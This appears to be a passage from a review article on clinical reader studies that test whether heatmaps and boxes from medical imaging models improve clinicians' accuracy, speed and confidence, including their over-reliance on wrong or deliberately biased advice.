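The ophthalmologists improved most on healthy eyes, and the boxes did not contribute to that gain. Unassisted, they saw disease in 43% of the eyes graded healthy in the reference standard. They may have been overcautious, or they may have noticed real abnormalities that were missing from the reference grades. The network was trained on grades from the same collection, so the ophthalmologists could have learned that collection's threshold for disease from its predictions. This would raise their score without making them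 better at finding disease.

When the network was wrong, the researchers detected no significant change in accuracy from either kind of assistance, but 90 such readings per condition were too few to rule out moderate harm. The paper also reports that boxes improved on the prediction alone when the network was right (P < 0.0001). That result is hard to reconcile with a total gain of ten readings and almost no change on the photographs the network got wrong.

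### Time and confidence

The boxes had a clearer effect on speed. Graders took 15.2 seconds per photograph unassisted, 15.9 with the prediction and 11.7 with the boxes. On healthy eyes the time fell from 16.3 seconds with the prediction to 11.2 with the boxes, and on mild eyes from 17.5 to 12.1. On moderate eyes the prediction alone had already reduced it to 11.7 seconds, and the further fall to 10.1 was not significant. (For mild eyes, the paper prints P = 0.180 for boxes against unassisted grading but calls the effect significant. The confidence intervals suggest a misprint for 0.018.)

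Boxes probably save time on a diseased eye because the grader does not have to search the whole retina. On a healthy eye, they may save time because the grader has nothing to check. The sparsity penalty leaves almost no positive scores on healthy retina, so a healthy eye that the network classified correctly would have had few boxes or none.

Practice may also explain why graders were faster with the boxes. The paper numbers the conditions 1 to 3, with the boxes last, and does not describe a random order. Graders in Google's study also got faster over time. But the second condition was no faster than the first, so any effect of practice would have had to appear suddenly in the third.

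Although the graders became more accurate, their confidence barely changed. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.8 unassisted, 3.7 with the prediction and 3.6 with the boxes, and none of the differences was significant. Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that self-reported confidence may be a poor measure of uncertainty.

The statistical analysis treats the readings as independent, although they come from six people looking at the same photographs. The intervals therefore probably understate the uncertainty about what other ophthalmologists would do. The researchers did not calculate in advance how many readers they needed.

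### Differences from the 2019 study

Heatmaps slowed graders down and made them less accurate on healthy eyes in Google's study, while boxes in the Tübingen study sped graders up without detectably reducing their accuracy on healthy eyes. The built-in map may not explain this difference, because the two experiments also differ in almost every other respect.

| | Google, 2019 | Tübingen, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
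| Readers | Ten ophthalmologists | Six ophthalmologists, three of them authors |
| Photographs per reader and condition | About 600 | 60 |
| Eyes without retinopathy | 70% | 33% |
| Disease included | Mild to proliferative | Mild and moderate |
| Decision | One of five grades | Any retinopathy or none |
| Marks | Green heatmap from integrated gradients | Up to 12 boxes from the network's own map |

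The choice of photographs matters most for accuracy. Taly and colleagues describe Google's sample as representative of people with diabetes who attend screening, while the Tübingen group deliberately included many photographs that its network got wrong. The network wrongly flagged 25% of healthy eyes in the reader study but only 2.3% in the full test set, so the readers' false alarm rates cannot be applied to a clinic or compared with the specificity that Sayres and colleagues measured.

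The grading tasks also differed. A box around a microaneurysm can be enough to decide whether an eye has any retinopathy, but it helps less in distinguishing moderate from severe disease. Google's graders also had to make that distinction, and the sparse BagNet itself makes it poorly.

The boxes differed from Google's heatmaps in form as well as origin. They showed only evidence for disease and left the tissue inside them visible, advantages that Navarre's circles share. The Tübingen readers never saw marks from integrated gradients. To test whether the origin of the marks matters, researchers would have to draw both kinds as identical boxes on photographs for which the two networks make the same prediction.

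### The argument over built-in explanations

Djoumessi and colleagues consider explanations added afterwards untrustworthy because they do not reflect how the model reached its decision. In a well-known version of this argument, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin says that an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. Her argument applies well to a second model trained to imitate the first, like the one Microsoft uses for tables, but less well to integrated gradients, which works on the network itself.

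Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Human experts often explain their judgements in terms that do not match how they reached them, and colleagues rely on those explanations anyway. The paper also cites an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with saliency maps than with the model's output alone. It does not address the Tübingen study, but its argument implies that a built-in map can fairly be judged by whether it helps graders more than an added one does. Nobody has shown that it does for retinal photographs.

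Later work from Tübingen has mostly extended the network. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) adds a component that relates distant parts of the picture, so a patch's score no longer depends on that patch alone. The resulting model produces a separate map for each grade, and the paper gives an example of correctly identified severe disease. *Clinically Interpretable Deep Learning via Sparse BagNets for Epiretinal Membrane* applies the sparse network to retinal scans and reports that its explanations agreed well with ophthalmologists' expertise. This agreement does not show that the explanations make ophthalmologists more accurate.

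In 2026 the group trained a BagNet on about 800,000 retinal photographs, mostly without using diagnoses, and then adapted it to particular diseases. Ofosu Mensah, Roa and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Interpretable Foundation Models for Retinal Fundus Images* that 67% of the BagNet's ten highest-scoring patches on IDRiD photographs contained lesions. The figure was 38% for heatmaps added to RETFound, a widely used retinal model with over 16 times as many parameters. The group did not test either kind of map with clinicians.

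## What overlays add to a prediction, and what happens when the prediction is wrong

Researchers have tested overlays on brain scans, skin lesions and chest X-rays as well as on retinal photographs. In several of these studies, some clinicians saw only a model's prediction, and comparisons with them showed that overlays usually added little. Other studies deliberately included wrong predictions to test whether overlays reduce over-reliance, which means following a model's advice when it is wrong. Overlays did not reliably reduce it, and they did harm when they made wrong advice look convincing. The main studies mostly used Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or marks drawn by people, so they are evidence about showing overlays to clinicians but only indirect evidence about integrated gradients.

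### Neurosurgeons grading brain tumours

A glioma is a tumour that grows from the brain's supporting cells. Surgeons use MRI scans to judge whether a patient has the most aggressive kind, glioblastoma, because this affects treatment. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues tested whether a model and its heatmaps improved that judgement. They recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada between October 2021 and February 2022, 23 of them residents or fellows. The model was right on 22 of the study's 25 scans.

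The neurosurgeons first graded each scan on their own. They then saw the model's prediction and could change their grade, and then saw a heatmap and could change it again. The researchers made the heatmaps with SmoothGrad, which they had chosen from 16 attribution methods because it best reflected what the model relied on. A weak result is therefore unlikely to be due to a poor choice of method.

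The first row of the table gives the neurosurgeons' average accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard deviations. The other rows pool all the readings and split them by whether the model was right.

| | Unassisted | With prediction | With prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 82.5% (79.5–85.5) | 87.7% (85.2–90.2) | 88.5% (86.1–90.9) |
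| Model right, 670 readings | 86% | 91% | 92% |
| Model wrong, 89 readings | 56% | 47% | 48% |

The prediction raised average accuracy by 5.2 points (P = 0.002). Adding the heatmap raised it by another 0.8 points, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.35). When the model was wrong, the neurosurgeons made eight fewer correct readings with its prediction than without it, and adding the heatmap produced a net gain of one correct reading.

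As Jin and colleagues conclude, the neurosurgeons improved mainly because their decisions moved towards the model's, but they switched to its answer more often when it was right. They did so in 38% of readings where they had been wrong and the model right (36 of 94), compared with 16% where they had been right and the model wrong (8 of 50). So they could already tell good advice from bad to some extent, probably by looking at the scan again, and a heatmap would have had to improve on that.

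After seeing the heatmap, they changed only 13 answers, nine of them for the better. In three cases they dropped a wrong answer that the model had also given, which is the kind of correction an overlay is meant to prompt. In two others they dropped a right answer for the model's wrong one.

The order of the steps may have hidden some of the benefit. As Jin and colleagues acknowledge, a person who has already answered twice may be reluctant to change their answer again. Google's 2019 study avoided this problem by showing each grader a given photograph only once, in a single condition.

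The heatmaps did not increase trust either. On a scale from 0 to 10, the neurosurgeons' average trust in the model rose from 5.3 to 6.7 when they saw its accuracy figures, and was 6.6 after they had used its predictions and heatmaps. Two thirds of the neurosurgeons wanted a heatmap for fewer than 30% of the scans, while three people wanted one for every scan.

### Skin lesions, sore throats and lung scans

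*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study, reports a clearer gain. Its 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with predictions alone (95% confidence interval 77.0% to 82.6%) and 82.7% with explanations as well (80.3% to 85.0%). The gain of 2.8 points was statistically significant (P = 0.013), and the P value implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 5.0 points. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

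This is good evidence that an explanation can add something to a prediction. But the title indicates that the explanations resembled dermatologists' reasoning, so the result may not apply to a plain heatmap.

A study of remote screening for strep throat shows why the comparison group matters. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants received a model's advice along with performance figures, the contributions of individual features, or examples. Average sensitivity was between 60% and 62% in all three groups, compared with 10% when participants used a standard clinical rule. People who saw only performance figures did about as well as the others, although the title credits explainable AI with the improvement. With around 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a difference of up to about 9 points.

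Studies that do not isolate the overlay report larger effects. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then again with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading time fell by about a quarter. Both changes may be partly due to the radiologists having already seen every image. A heatmap that highlights a spot on the lung also shows what the model has found, so the improvement may come from the prediction as much as from the explanation.

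### Deliberately biased models

The largest of these experiments tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. They read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

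All 457 clinicians first saw two cases without a model. They then saw three with an ordinary model's predictions and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to also see explanations, which University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes as heatmaps laid over the X-rays. The table gives the change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

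| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heatmaps added 1.5 points with the ordinary model. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a rough interval of −2 to 5 points for that difference, so the true effect may be zero.

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not (interval −2.7 to 7.2), so heatmaps may have helped a little or done slight harm. Even at the top of the interval, they would have undone less than two thirds of the damage from the biased predictions.

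By these estimates, the model without heatmaps would do more harm than good once about 20% of its predictions were biased in this way, compared with about 33% with heatmaps. That margin would be useful if it were real, but it rests on two differences that could both be due to chance.

The biased models' heatmaps marked irrelevant features, so the clinicians had a clue that something was wrong. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that a clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating". In the experiment, that meant recognising that a mark on an irrelevant feature was a reason to distrust the model.

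*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Aktas and colleagues, 2026) describes models for diagnosing collapsed lung that relied on the chest drains doctors use to treat it. A heatmap that marks the drain exposes this fault. But it helps a doctor only if they know that the mark shows what the model used, and realise that a drain is a consequence of the diagnosis and so can't be evidence for a new one.

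Other faults are spread over the whole image, so a heatmap could hardly point to them. Durak and colleagues also describe a fault of this kind, in mammography models that learned the look of one manufacturer's images.

### When an accurate explanation accompanies wrong advice

Averages over all cases can hide opposite effects. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) separated these effects by rating the explanations as well as the advice. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: advice alone, advice with a Grad-CAM heatmap, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. The researchers chose X-rays so that the advice was right 70% of the time.

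Three radiologists rated how much of the information in each explanation was correct. An explanation can be largely accurate even when the advice is wrong. For example, a heatmap might mark a real shadow on the lung, but the model attributes the shadow to bleeding when the cause is an infection. Kayser and colleagues name the four combinations of advice and explanation after their expected effect on the reader.

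| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation mostly accurate | Convincing | Misleading |
| Explanation mostly inaccurate | Confusing | Revealing |

Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. But in the misleading and confusing cases, clinicians with heatmaps were 4.9 points less accurate than those with advice alone (P < 0.05). In the convincing and revealing cases, heatmaps with text raised accuracy by 6.3 points over advice alone, or by 4.3 according to another passage in the paper. Heatmaps without text added only about 2 points.

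The balance might be better in a hospital. The researchers chose examples so that every level of explanation quality was well represented, but wrong advice normally comes with worse explanations. Explanations that make wrong advice look right would therefore be rarer than in the experiment, and explanations that reveal the error would be more common.

When the advice was wrong, clinicians who saw only a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. If the text was also mostly accurate, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong advice than clinicians who saw no explanation. Adding a heatmap therefore reduced over-reliance on persuasive text, which is the study's best evidence that overlays can protect people.

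Clinicians' preferences predicted these effects poorly. They ranked text highest and heatmaps lowest, slightly below no explanation. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the researchers had made all four models equally accurate. Average time per X-ray rose from 36.0 seconds with advice alone to 39.6 with a heatmap and 43.1 with both a heatmap and text.

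### Boxes and comparison images

In November 2024, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) published an experiment that compared two ways of supporting diagnostic advice on chest X-rays. One group of physicians saw boxes around the areas that supposedly supported the advice. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition beside the patient's own. The 220 participants, including 132 radiologists, each read eight X-rays, six with correct advice and two with incorrect advice. Radiologists had written the advice and drawn the boxes to imitate a good model, so no attribution method was used.

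| | Boxes | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on right advice | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on wrong advice | 19.6 | 23.5 |

When the advice was correct, physicians did 7.5 points better with boxes, with an interval of about 4 to 11 if the readings are treated as independent. When the advice was wrong, they did 2.5 points worse with boxes, but the interval runs from about −11 to 6, so the experiment cannot show whether boxes increased or reduced the harm. Physicians were equally confident in their diagnoses with both kinds of support.

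About three quarters of the readings with wrong advice ended in a wrong diagnosis. Some of these physicians would have been wrong anyway. For example, many physicians missed a broken rib on one X-ray even when the advice was right. All the advice came with support, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind of support was better than none.

The researchers measured trust by how quickly physicians agreed with the advice. Physicians agreed faster with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as reliance without checking, and Yi, one of the researchers, warned in the press release about relying "too much on whatever the computer tells us". But the measure is better evidence of speed than of blind trust, because a radiologist who looks inside the box, sees the fracture and agrees within ten seconds gets the same score as one who agrees without looking.

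### What a 2026 review found

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) covers 51 studies up to November 2025 in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Grad-CAM appeared in 20 of these and integrated gradients in six. The review counts how many results point in each direction but does not combine them into an average effect.

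Of the 34 studies that directly measured decisions, 23 reported a positive effect, six a mixed effect, four no effect and one a negative effect. These figures overstate how useful explanations are. Ud Din and colleagues list the whole gain among Jin's neurosurgeons as a positive result, although most of it came from the prediction, as they note later in the review. Because the count mixes the effects of predictions and overlays, it cannot show how often an overlay improves on a prediction.

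Only six studies directly tested safety, for example by including cases that the model had got wrong. Two found that explanations made decisions safer, two found the opposite, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the unfavourable studies, clinicians followed 86% of the predictions that the researchers had chosen because they were wrong. By contrast, 24 of 33 studies reported that explanations increased trust or confidence, which is an improvement only if the predictions clinicians trust are correct.

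The evidence is also limited. About two thirds of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and the review rates around 60% as having a high risk of bias.

In one of the better studies, 45 emergency department physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while treating patients. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. This suggests that laboratory studies may overstate the effect of any kind of assistance, because their participants, unlike busy physicians, have agreed to consider a model's advice on every case.

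### Directing the eye

An overlay could help simply by showing the clinician where to look. Some of the neurosurgeons in Jin's study said that heatmaps helped them find lesions that are easy to miss. If this is the main benefit, overlays should help most when the difficulty is finding something small, and people with less practice at searching should gain more than experts.

The heatmap added almost nothing for gliomas, which are usually large enough to see at once. In the Tübingen study of retinal photographs, where graders had to search for tiny lesions, boxes saved time. Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports a study by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which annotated chest X-rays improved the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency physicians. Radiologists' accuracy improved only slightly, and not significantly, though they became more confident.

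But studies of lung lesions, which radiologists also have to search for, have had mixed results. In the experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite, saliency maps made radiologists better at finding the lesions. In a 2023 experiment by Tang and colleagues, which Kayser and colleagues cite, maps of lung nodule locations did not improve performance. A prediction that a nodule is present already gives a radiologist a reason to search, and a skilled radiologist may then find it without a map.

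### Showing where but not why

Jin's neurosurgeons also complained that heatmaps marked an area without showing why it mattered. One wondered whether a marked region was dead tissue at the centre of the tumour. He or she then noticed more dead tissue elsewhere that the map had not marked, and found this confusing. The neurosurgeons gave the maps an average of 6.1 out of 10 for how well they matched their own judgement, but they disagreed widely about the same map.

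An overlay of this kind cannot settle a disagreement about the meaning of a feature such as a circled red dot in Navarre. If the problem is that it gives no reasons, adding them should help. The dermatology result and the gain from combining heatmaps with text in the study by Kayser and colleagues are both encouraging. But in that study, text alone made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Bad reasons can also persuade people, so an explanation that satisfies clinicians may be less safe than one that leaves them with questions.

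### Making wrong advice look supported

An overlay might also make clinicians more likely to over-rely on a prediction, because the overlay looks like evidence. Durak and colleagues distinguish a plausible explanation, which matches what a clinician expects to see, from a faithful one, which reflects what the model computed. An overlay can be plausible without being faithful, and a clinician cannot tell whether it is faithful by looking at it.

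An integrated gradients overlay can still mislead a clinician when the prediction is wrong, because completeness holds for wrong scores as well as right ones. If a model wrongly gives a healthy lung a high score for pneumonia, the overlay may mark part of the lung, and a clinician who already suspects pneumonia may take the marked area as evidence of it.

The experiments do not support the strongest version of this idea, that overlays generally make wrong advice more persuasive. Clinicians in Jabbour's study did slightly better against the biased model with heatmaps than without them, and the confidence interval makes it unlikely that heatmaps lowered their accuracy by more than about 3 percentage points. The neurosurgeons in Jin's study hardly changed their answers in either direction.

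In the study by Kayser and colleagues, a heatmap harmed decisions when it marked something real in support of wrong advice, and could help when it was visibly wrong. This suggests that people can use an overlay to check the model only when the model's errors also produce strange marks. The loss of accuracy on healthy eyes in Google's 2019 study may be a related effect.

### Whether training or better design would help

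Clinicians in these experiments had little time to learn how to read overlays. Those in Jabbour's study saw only six cases with a model, three of them biased, so they had little chance to learn what a suspicious heatmap looks like. In Google's 2019 study, the harm on healthy eyes faded as graders gained practice. Training might therefore help, especially if it included examples of overlays that mark chest drains, labels and other irrelevant objects. None of these experiments compared trained with untrained clinicians, so they do not test this.

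The models are also dated. Jin's model was right on 88% of its scans, and Kayser and colleagues set their model's accuracy at 70%. A more accurate model would make fewer errors that an overlay could expose, but clinicians would also get less practice at spotting them.

Changing the design of an explanation may help more than adding detail. The two studies in which Ud Din and colleagues found a safety benefit both used explanations intended to make clinicians think again. One deliberately added friction to the decision, and the other presented contrasting explanations. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis with 28 clinicians, increasing the level of explanation made the system harder to understand and reduced diagnostic accuracy.

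Jin and colleagues suggest letting clinicians open an explanation when they want one. This would save time and suit the many neurosurgeons who rarely asked for heatmaps. But the neurosurgeons were most likely to ask when they disagreed with the model, and over-reliance happens when people agree with it. After seeing a wrong prediction, they agreed with it in 47 of 89 readings, and in those cases they would often have left an optional heatmap closed.

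A trial of training or design would also need to show that clinicians used the explanation's content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a suitable control. Its researchers randomly shuffled which features the explanation credited with a recommended insulin dose, without telling the physicians. An imaging study could do the same with heatmaps taken from other patients' scans. Google's 2019 study lacked this control. If training worked, clinicians would learn to distrust other patients' heatmaps while still benefiting from the real ones.
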